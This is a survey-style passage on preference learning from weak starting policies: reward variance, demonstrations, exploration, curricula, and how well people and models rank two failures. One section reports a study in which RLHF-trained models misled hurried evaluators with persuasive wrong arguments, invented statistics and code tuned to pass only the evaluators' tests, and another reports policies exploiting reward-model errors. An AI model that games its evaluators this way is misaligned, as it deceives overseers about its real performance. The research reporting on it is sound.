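*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, treats skipping bad pairs as normal human behaviour. It includes several imperfect simulated teachers. One skips a pair when even the better clip falls below a threshold, and another answers "equal" when the difference between the two clips is small. On a four-legged walking robot, the hardest kind of task in the benchmark, policies trained with either of these teachers did better than those trained with one that always picked the better clip.

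This seems to conflict with the experiment by Tien and colleagues, in which skipping bad pairs led to a far worse policy. One likely reason for the difference is where *B-Pref* puts the threshold:

threshold = 0.1 × (clip length / episode length) × the policy's current average return.

A clip is therefore too bad to compare only if it earns less than a tenth of what the policy earns on average over the same time. Suppose a clip lasts 50 steps and an episode lasts 1,000. When the policy averages 200 points per episode, the teacher skips pairs in which both clips earn less than 1 point. When it averages 800, the cut-off is 4 points. When the policy earns nothing, the cut-off is zero, and the teacher skips nothing as long as rewards can't be negative. The simulated teacher's cut-off is lowest at the cold start, when a person with a fixed standard would reject the most. The benchmark's tasks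 also reward partial progress, so few clips are completely worthless. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a judge who rejects everything in the first week.

A strict judge would remove most of the early data. If a policy succeeds once in ten attempts, only 19 pairs in 100 contain a success, and 18 of those also contain a failure. These mixed pairs are valuable because they can show what separates success from failure. But if the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, only two pairs in 100 remain, and the reward model learns almost nothing about which failures are closer to success.

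Dropping the pairs also hides how often judges reject both answers, and on which prompts. Rho and Lee consider the share of rejected pairs a useful measure of the policy. If it is very low, they suggest ordinary comparisons are probably enough, since nearly every answer is acceptable. If it is very high, they recommend improving the policy, for example with another round of SFT on good answers.

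## The view that the starting behaviour should be improved before comparisons are collected

Judges can only compare what the policy produces, and a weak policy mostly produces failures. Some researchers conclude that developers should improve the policy, or at least make its behaviour more varied, before asking for comparisons. Judges would still answer the same question, but they would have better behaviour to compare.

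### Nearly equal scores make training slow

The most general argument for this view is mathematical. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how fast a policy can improve under a given reward model. The key quantity is the *reward variance*, which is how widely the scores vary across the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt x:

V(x) = Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

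where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy. The theorem concerns the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by some fixed amount γ. This time is at least

constant × (average of V over the training prompts)^(−1/3),

where V is measured for the starting policy. The constant depends on γ, on the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, on the maximum length of an answer and on how sharply the network's outputs respond to its parameters. If the variance falls to an eighth, the minimum time doubles. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores, and it holds however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

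The proof starts from how a language model turns logits into probabilities. If all the likely answers score about the same, moving probability from one to another hardly changes the average score, so the training gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also close to zero, so the gradient doesn't grow quickly after a few steps and the policy moves slowly for a long time.

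If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the scores of a policy that succeeds half the time have a variance of 0.25, and those of a policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts have a variance of about 0.01. The minimum time is nearly three times as long for the weaker policy. If a policy never succeeds, the variance is zero and training never starts.

Another of their results supports the view more directly. In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, training on a reward model can raise the true reward quickly even if the model ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as it scores one very good answer far above all the others. The time this takes is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of that answer under the starting policy. SFT on good answers can raise p, and raising it from 0.1% to 1% cuts the bound to a tenth.

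Razin and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that had already been through SFT. A strong public reward model served as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its labels for different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. Because variance grows with the scale of the scores, they put all the models on a common scale.

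| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy's answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy's answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
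| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranks every pair correctly, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, even the unsqueezed true reward improved the policy less than a learned one. The gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with the reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of the two predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The advantage of high variance was temporary, because with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate and did not lead to a higher true reward.

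These results support improving the policy less strongly than they appear to, because variance doesn't depend on the level of the scores. Four failures that score −1.0, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.4 have a variance of 0.055, slightly more than that of a policy that succeeds on one attempt in 20 when successes score 1 and failures 0. So the theorem gives no reason to avoid failures that the reward model scores differently. In the table, training the reward model on the policy's own answers doubled the variance without any change to the policy, which suggests a different remedy. Improving the policy is necessary when its failures are so alike that no reward model could usefully separate them.

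### Twenty minutes of demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) improved the starting behaviour for the method of Christiano and colleagues on nine games. They first trained the policy to imitate an expert game tester, who played between three and nine episodes of each game. A judge then compared 500 pairs of clips from the policy's own attempts. The reward model trained on these labels, and the policy then trained on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards. After that, the usual loop began, in which the policy practises, the judge compares new clips and the reward model trains on the new labels, up to a total of 6,800 labels. In most runs, the judge was a program that knew the true score.

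One version also produced labels without a judge by pairing each early clip with random clips from the expert's play and marking the expert's clip as better, which added 1,000 labels. The table gives approximate scores for this version and for comparisons without demonstrations.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
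| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past several hazards before scoring. An untrained player almost never does, so in a large share of pairs neither clip contains any points and the judge declares a tie. The reward model can't learn what scoring looks like from these ties. In the ninth game, Hero, extra labels didn't help without demonstrations either.

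The demonstrations also took little time to produce. The five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play at the speed of the game, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 labels an hour. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly in the games that needed them.

Training on both demonstrations and comparisons worked better than imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the training included the automatic labels. The final policies still performed far below the expert in most of the games the expert played well.

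A human judge can recognise progress before any points appear, which might be an advantage over the program at the start. But when human contractors preferred clips in which the player seemed to explore in particular directions, the policy became trapped in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the player died, and the policy became passive. Rewarding partial progress had worked for Christiano and colleagues in Enduro, where every overtaken car counts, but it seems to work less well when the useful steps are hard to recognise in a clip of less than two seconds.

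### Answers that the model revises itself

For language models, InstructGPT set the pattern of doing SFT before collecting comparisons, so its judges mainly saw attempts to answer a request rather than continuations of it. OpenAI's tests compared the final models with models trained by SFT alone, so they measured the benefit of adding comparisons but not the benefit of starting with SFT.

Good answers can come from a model instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, the model revises its own failures before any answers are compared. The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests. The model answers such a request, critiques the answer using a principle from a short written list, and rewrites the answer to address the critique. It can repeat these steps several times with different principles. The developers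 then train a model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The model produces pairs of answers only after this supervised stage, and another AI model judges which answer in each pair is less harmful.

Anthropic said it used the supervised stage to change the model's typical answers before reinforcement learning, which would then need less exploration and time. The reasoning is the same as in the Atari experiments. If a helpful-only model complies with a dangerous request in both answers, a comparison can only favour the one with less detailed instructions. After the supervised stage, at least one answer is likely to be acceptable.

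Self-revision depends on the model being able to recognise and repair its failures. A model that gives a harmful answer may still be able to identify what is wrong with it, but a model that writes a wrong proof often can't find the mistake.

### Exploring before the first question

A robot with random settings twitches around its starting position. Two clips of this are hard for anyone to rank, and the ranking would teach the reward model little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the policy explore for 10,000 steps before asking the first question. During this time it gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

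exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour),

where the neighbours are the states already visited. A state two units from its k-th nearest neighbour earns 0.69, and one a tenth of a unit away earns −2.3. No judge or demonstration is involved.

With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward on three walking and running robots. A version of the method of Christiano and colleagues couldn't match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with more answers. However, PEBBLE also uses a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, and recalculates the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards alone helped a lot, and adding exploration further improved both the speed of learning and the final result. Adding exploration to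 the older method also helped on two of the three robots.

PEBBLE taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip from 50 comparisons made by people, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. PEBBLE's judges were the researchers themselves, who presumably knew what a useful answer would be.

Exploration makes the policy's failures more varied, though it doesn't make the policy better at the task. The variety helps because a reward model can only learn from comparisons about features that vary. If a robot arm tries many positions, it might knock the cup onto the shelf once or twice, and then some pairs would differ in whether the cup was placed. The chance of such an accident shrinks rapidly as the number of necessary steps grows. The robot can also keep finding new ways to move its arm without ever touching the cup.

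### A head start for the reward model

Developers can also train the reward model before they collect comparisons. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) presents a method, SDP, that relies on a random policy's behaviour being nearly always bad. SDP collects 50,000 steps of this behaviour, labels each step with the lowest reward the task allows, such as zero, and trains the reward model to predict these labels. The policy then trains briefly on the same data and some new experience. This changes its behaviour, so judges don't use their first comparisons on behaviour the reward model has already learned to score low.

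Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning methods, including PEBBLE, and tested each combination on nine simulated robot tasks. SDP significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 cases and never made it significantly worse. The data it uses could even come from a related task, as when poor attempts at standing helped a robot learn to walk. In a study with 16 people, SDP had a significant advantage over PEBBLE on two balancing tasks, with only 40 or 48 comparisons per run. This is better evidence than most of the field provides, since fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies they reviewed from 2012 to 2024 included tests on people other than the authors.

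SDP gives the reward model something like the "both are bad" votes of the previous view, without taking any of the judges' time. But the zero point may not last, because ordinary comparisons don't keep the known failures at the minimum.

Another problem arises when PEBBLE's exploration phase ends and the policy has to start following a reward model trained on only a few labels. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that performance dropped sharply at this switch, especially when some labels were wrong. A poor reward model can quickly erase what the policy learned while exploring.

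They solve this by training the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so that the policy's reward does not change abruptly when training switches to comparisons. RIME combines this "warm start" with a filter that ignores labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions and reverses the most implausible ones. The table shows the contribution of each part for a walking robot, measured by return, and for a robot arm that presses a button, measured by success rate.

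| Method | Walking, 10% wrong labels | Walking, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| With warm start | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| With filter | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| With both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

The warm start alone made little difference. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the results varied so much between runs that a gain of 50 or 70 points may be due to chance. The warm start mattered more when combined with the filter, probably because the filter relies on the reward model's predictions from the beginning. With both, RIME learned backflips from 100 comparisons by five students with no background in robotics, although nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts.

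SDP first trains the reward model to give low reward to typical early behaviour, while RIME first trains it to give high reward to unfamiliar behaviour. Neither initial preference is based on the task, so the comparisons have to correct both. A preference for novelty seems riskier when labels are few, because a robot can keep finding new states without getting closer to its goal.

### From wide gaps to narrow ones

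Even with a fixed set of answers, developers can choose which comparisons the policy learns from first. A curriculum usually starts with pairs whose answers differ widely in quality. In *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) build several pairs from the rated answers to each prompt. Their method, Curry-DPO, trains first on pairs that match the best answer with a much worse one, then on pairs closer in quality. A model based on Zephyr-7B and trained this way scored 7.43 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. On other test sets, Pattnaik and colleagues found gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO.

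*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies the idea to image generators. A reward model ranks M images for the same prompt, and the algorithm divides the pairs into B batches by their difference in rank. Batch k contains the differences between

(M − 1)(B − k)/B and (M − 1)(B − k + 1)/B.

With ten images and three batches, training begins with pairs six to nine places apart, then adds those three to six places apart, and finally the closest ones. Later variants for language models also sort by prompt difficulty and replace the DPO reference model when the policy has moved far enough from it.

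One possible reason for this order comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which judges rarely choose the worse answer when the gap in reward is wide. The first updates are therefore more likely to go in the right direction. But pairs with wide gaps provide little information about the exact rewards, so a curriculum eventually has to include pairs with narrow gaps.

This helps less at a real cold start, because a failing policy doesn't produce answers that differ widely in quality, so someone has to supply the better one. The supplied answer can also be too good, as Geng and colleagues found when their 8B student got worse after training on comparisons in which both answers were far above its level.

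Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, select pairs in nearly the opposite way. Their model writes a summary of a user's preferences, which should help to predict which of two items the user will choose. To find useful training examples, they compare a general model with a version fine-tuned to make such predictions. They keep an example only if the fine-tuned model gives the user's actual choice a probability between two limits, and if

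log(probability from the fine-tuned model / probability from the general model)

is among the highest in the data. This excludes examples that are hopeless and also examples that are already easy, which a curriculum would use first. The difference makes sense because their model has been through extensive SFT before it sees these examples. A beginner may gain more from the easy ones.

When comparisons come from a judge, developers can instead choose which pairs to ask about. PEBBLE tested random pairs, pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and pairs that the reward model rated close to 50–50. Both kinds of uncertain pairs worked better than random ones on the four-legged robot, but not on two simpler robots. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from choosing pairs by disagreement in Atari and went back to random pairs. Uncertainty is probably a poor guide at the very start, because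 an untrained reward model is uncertain about every pair.

### Practice in 2026

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is now routine for language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed agents that research a question by searching and reading the web in many steps. They found that most systems trained with reinforcement learning are first fine-tuned on a small set of examples. Each example is a complete run, in which the agent plans, calls its tools in the correct format, reads the results and writes an answer.

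This set is mainly meant to teach the agent to use its tools properly. Without it, two attempts may both fail because of a badly formatted search request, and comparing them doesn't show which research was better. After training on it, the agent still fails on many questions, but its failures differ in, for example, where it looked and which sources it trusted. SFT can therefore make comparisons between failures more useful, even if it produces few successes.

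Other developers use far more supervision. Liu and colleagues trained their 8B model on 540,000 synthetic examples before using 112,000 for reinforcement learning. To check the synthetic examples, they had a language model write several summaries of a user's preferences and discarded any that didn't allow a model to predict a later choice by that user. A model then merged the rest into one summary, which had to pass the same kind of test. Their SFT data therefore had an acceptance threshold, although the pairs of items recorded only which one the user preferred.

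The exploration and warm-start methods come from work on simulated robots, where a random policy starts with no useful behaviour. A pretrained language model already has a wide range of behaviour, but it needs to produce the relevant part of that range more often. Where a verifier exists, developers can also mix in easier tasks.

### Where a better start is unavailable or harmful

Improving the policy first takes demonstrations, which developers may not be able to get. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. People can often still judge the results. In one experiment they describe, an agent trained on people's feedback played better than its trainers. Comparisons are most attractive for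 tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate, and the advice to begin with demonstrations does not help with those tasks.

Language models face a similar limit. Geng and colleagues found that imitation helped the model they trained only when the answers came from a stronger model. The strongest model has no stronger one to imitate. Its developers can pay experts to write answers, have the model revise its own answers, or select its rare successes, but on the hardest tasks any of these methods may produce too few good examples.

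Demonstrations can also hold a policy back. In Enduro, the expert played rather badly, and the policy did better without the demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never used the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Labels that automatically preferred the expert's clips lowered the policy's score there. A NeurIPS reviewer of the Atari paper (2018) raised this concern about the design, because the algorithm never deletes the demonstrations from its memory and poor ones could keep pulling the policy in the wrong direction. Ibarz and colleagues tried to solve the problem by phasing out imitation. This improved the results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the two games where demonstrations mattered most, so developers would need to know in advance whether it would help on their task.

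Li and colleagues describe two related weaknesses of SFT for research agents. An agent that copies one way of breaking down a question may not look for others. It also trains only on runs in which the teacher took every previous step, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. If SFT makes all of a policy's answers follow the same pattern, it may also lower reward variance by bringing their scores closer together. The theorem of Razin and colleagues then predicts slow training, even though the answers have improved.

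Like the model that Tien and colleagues trained without the worst pairs, a reward model trained only on comparisons from an improved policy may also score bad behaviour inaccurately. Ibarz and colleagues kept the early comparisons but still needed new ones. When they froze a successful reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and the true score fell while the predicted reward rose. When comparisons continued during training, judges could mark down such behaviour soon after it appeared.

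The objection to SDP is that failed attempts can contain useful steps. Muslimani and Taylor acknowledge that giving every step the minimum reward biases the reward model. They measured the bias and found it small, because a random policy's steps earn almost no reward on their tasks. The minimum reward becomes a less accurate label as the policy improves. A robot that drops the cup just before reaching the shelf has done most of the task correctly, and a long proof may contain one wrong line among fifty good ones. Labelling every step of these attempts with the lowest reward would teach the reward model to score the good steps as low as the mistake.

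## Can people and models tell which of two failures is worse?

A comparison between two failures teaches the right direction only if the judge picks the less bad one. Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability a, and the reward model still gives both answers the same score. The average push in the right direction is then

(2a − 1) / 2,

which is 0.5 for a perfect judge, 0.21 for one who is right 71% of the time, 0.05 at 55% and zero at 50%. More labels can make up for a weak push, though a judge at 55% needs about 20 times as many as a judge at 71% to establish the direction with the same certainty.

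Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because they don't cancel out. If judges tend to prefer the more persuasive of two wrong answers, collecting more labels only makes the reward model fit that preference more precisely.

### Wrong answers with a known order

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested language models as judges of wrong answers. They chose four tasks in which they could calculate how wrong an answer was:

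- In Knowledge Crosswords, a model fills three blanks in a set of linked facts. The measure is the share of blanks it gets right.
- In a network puzzle, it looks for the shortest path between two points. The measure is 1 − (length found − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length). If the shortest path has length 5 and the longest 15, a path of 8 scores 0.7 and one of 11 scores 0.4.
- In biography writing, the measure is the share of factual claims that Wikipedia supports.
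- In a multiple-choice test of common sense, a separate model called Vera rates how plausible each option is.

Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers removed the correct answers and had the same three models judge pairs of the wrong ones. A judge either compared two answers directly or scored answers from 0 to 5, five at a time, with the higher-scoring answer counted as better. The researchers also tried the probability a model gave each answer, and two rules that needed no judge.

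The average accuracy over all methods was 55%. Picking the longer answer was slightly worse than tossing a coin, and picking the one that came up more often among the ten was right about 56% of the time. GPT-4o was the best judge:

| Method, with GPT-4o as judge | Pairs kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | All | 56.2% |
| Direct comparison in both orders | About 60%, where the two choices agree | 62.4% |
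| Scores | Half, with the widest score gaps | 64.1% |
| Scores | A tenth, with the widest score gaps | 70.9% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that scoring works best, but most of its advantage seems to come from discarding the close calls, since the two methods are almost level when they keep a similar share of the pairs. The 71% figure is for a judge that may decline nine pairs out of ten. Without any filter, scoring got only 43% of pairs right on the two tasks where the researchers report it, because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same score, which counted as an error.

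The weaker judges often chose an answer based on its position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4o chose the same answer both times in 60% of pairs, Llama in 29% and GPT-3.5 in 13%. A judge picking at random would choose the same answer about half the time.

Judges were also more accurate when the gap between the two answers was larger. In Knowledge Crosswords, accuracy was 70% when one answer had three more correct blanks than the other, 64% with two more and 52% with one more. There are only three blanks, so the 70% figure comes from pairs in which one answer was completely right. When the gap was one blank, judges picked a perfect answer over one with two correct blanks 53% of the time, but picked an answer with one correct blank over one with none only 46% of the time. Both are close to chance, but if anything, the same gap was harder to see between two very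 bad answers.

GPT-4o was worse at comparing its own wrong answers than those of other models. On the pairs with the widest score gaps, averaged over the four tasks, it was right on 69% of pairs written by Llama and 72% of those written by GPT-3.5, but only 52% of its own. The questions GPT-4o gets wrong are presumably hard, but difficulty can't fully explain the result, because Llama, a much weaker model, judged GPT-4o's answers correctly 65% of the time. Some of these figures rest on very little data. On GPT-4o's wrong crosswords, the three judges scored exactly 80%, 40% and 20%, which suggests there may have been as few as five pairs.

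Models that were better at a task were also better at ranking failures on it. On chess puzzles and a harder set of network problems, scoring with the widest gaps averaged only 55% accuracy, and direct comparison in both orders averaged 58.5%.

### Newer model judges

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, and current models can do much more. Later tests show what makes judging hard, but they mostly involve pairs in which one answer is right, so they don't measure how well models compare two failures.

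Being able to solve a problem helps in judging answers to it, but isn't enough. *S2J* (2025) found that models that solve more problems also judge more pairs correctly, and that accuracy rises to about 95% when the judge has the correct answer. Yet models misjudged between 15% and 35% of the problems they had solved themselves. An answer key would probably help less when both answers are wrong, because the judge can't just pick the one that matches the key and still has to work out which is worse.

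Formal proofs can be checked by a computer, but they were difficult for judges that only read them. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on proofs with five kinds of planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 46% to 72% of pairs, depending on the kind of error, and GPT-5.2 on 26% to 46%. CompassJudger-14B, a model built for evaluation, was right on every pair with inserted Python code but on only 2% of those with a wordy incorrect proof. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are probably out of date, but the unevenness across kinds of error matters more here. If a judge can reliably spot one kind of failure but usually misses another, its mistakes follow a pattern that a policy can learn. A proof checker would avoid those mistakes, but it can't rank two invalid proofs because it rejects both.

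Model judges do well when the worse attempt ends in an obvious disaster. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash read descriptions of simulated moon landings from five stages of a policy's training. When two landings ended differently and one was a crash, the judges' rankings agreed perfectly with the true reward. When one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time, the rankings agreed only 62% to 66% of the time.

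*Ordinal Credit Assignment* attributes much of this disagreement to the reward, which included details outside the stated goal. The same doubt applies to some of Yao and colleagues' results. Accuracy was lowest on the common-sense questions, at 52%, but the "true" order there came from Vera's ratings, which may be wrong, so the low score could reflect either poor judgments or a poor measure of wrongness.

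### Training on the labels

Yao and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers at a time. Three sets of labels came from GPT-4o, and a fourth came directly from the measure of wrongness, so it was perfectly accurate by that measure. The answers came either from Llama alone or from all three models, which made eight versions in total. Across these versions and the four tasks, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The remaining wrong answers also became less wrong, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1.

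The table shows the share of correct answers when the training pairs came from all three models.

| Task | Before training | Two wrong answers, GPT-4o's widest score gaps | Two wrong answers, perfect labels | One right and one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 56.5% | 58.1% | 78.7% |
| Common sense | 66.9% | 67.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 26.8% |
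| Biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | 8.6% | – |

Pairs with a right answer were better overall, with an average gain of 13.4 points on the three tasks where the researchers tried them, but nearly all of the advantage came from the crosswords. On the shortest-path task, pairs of failures labeled by GPT-4o did slightly better than pairs with a right answer, even though the policy rarely succeeded at the start. One would expect this on such a task, because a path that is only a little too long is nearly the right answer. Yao and colleagues add that open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement than multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible wrong answers.

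The benefit depended on the task and the training method, however. On medical exam questions and college science problems, for which the researchers had no measure of wrongness, training on pairs of wrong answers didn't help, and in most versions accuracy fell slightly. Four alternatives to DPO failed on the shortest-path task without further tuning. One of them, SimPO, collapsed in all six attempts, although Geng and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well as DPO on their own pairs. Training on shortest paths made answers to a different network problem, maximum flow, much less wrong on average, but the share of correct answers rose only from 6.9% to about 8%.

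### If better labels don't help

More accurate labels didn't produce more correct answers, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that a gap is enough. The perfect labels in the table raised accuracy by 4.9 points on average, while GPT-4o's labels, which were wrong for about three in ten pairs, raised it by 7.0. Across all the versions, label accuracy was weakly related to how much less wrong the answers became, but not significantly related to how many became correct.

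This result is encouraging because an imperfect judge seems to be good enough. It also needs explaining, because if the policy improves when labels favour the less wrong answer, more accurate labels should help. One possible explanation is that random errors partly cancel, as the formula at the start predicts. Another is that GPT-4o's labels came only from pairs with wide score gaps, while the perfect labels apparently included narrow ones. Geng and colleagues found that models learn more from wider gaps, up to a point. On biographies, where quality varies continuously, the gains clearly rose with label accuracy.

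Some of the gain may have nothing to do with which answer was less wrong. Training on any pair from the right task might teach a useful format or make the model more decisive. Lee and colleagues found that reversed pairs also improved their student, which is consistent with this explanation. Training on the same pairs with random labels, and again with reversed ones, would test it, but none of the four sets of labels was tested this way. The gains therefore show that training on pairs of failures can help, but not that the order of the failures is the reason.

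### How people come to approve wrong answers

Human judges often have too little time to check an answer and go partly by how convincing it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after a model was trained on a reward meant to imitate human judgement.

In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct, after seeing a model's choice and its argument. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people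 wrote only a couple of simple tests each.

Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rates below only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators judged one answer at a time, but the figures in effect compare two failures. The last column gives the chance that an evaluator who approves just one of the two wrong answers approves the one from after training, assuming the two decisions are independent.

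| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Later answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 73% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 73% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 69% |

The story questions had only two options, so any two wrong answers made the same choice and differed only in their arguments. People were much more likely to accept the later argument, which was more consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics. Since both answers were equally wrong, a reward model trained on such preferences would learn what makes an argument persuasive.

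With programs, the worse of two failures can look better to evaluators. In one example, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later one 26.8%, but the later one passed every test the evaluators wrote. The later program was also harder to read, with nested loops and no helper functions. Wen and colleagues don't say how often the worse program looked better. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the mistake.

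The model's failures were much easier to catch before training. Its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and its wrong programs typically failed the first test. So people may judge failures better at a cold start than later, when the policy has learned what they tend not to check.

### The dispute over the training set-up

It is unclear how readily ordinary training produces such persuasive failures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that the reward models for the story task never received the story, so these models could reward answers only for how plausible they sounded. The policy received only the beginning of each story, and in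 about 88% of cases that wasn't enough to determine the answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena rewards, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they again left out the text missing from the original experiment but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the original result, but the choice of model or prompt also made a difference.

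In a reply included with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that cutting text short is common when computing power is limited, and that they never trained the model directly to deceive. They accept that what counts as unintended is debatable. Their defense of the reward model is reasonable, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention these limits.

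The critique matters less for ranking failures than it might seem, because it concerns how the persuasive answers arose, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. The people in that study had the whole story and still approved well over half of the later wrong answers. These approval rates are good evidence that judges under pressure can prefer the more persuasive failure, but they are a poor guide to how often such failures will arise in a well-run project.

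### Clinicians comparing medical answers

Experts may judge better, particularly if they can decide what matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers, made by more than 736 clinicians. In about 5,200 of these comparisons, the clinician also rated both answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, with a negative rating meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

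| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, because in 46% of choices the preferred answer was not rated less harmful, and in 39% it was not rated more accurate. But most of those cases are ties on a scale with only five points. When the ratings did differ, the clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. These two figures are probably too high, because the same person rated the answers and chose between them, and liking an answer can influence every rating of it.

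Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with fits of 0.588 and 0.551, where 1 is perfect. All the features together reached 0.731, well short of the sum, so the two groups overlap heavily. Completeness is also partly a matter of substance in medicine, since leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

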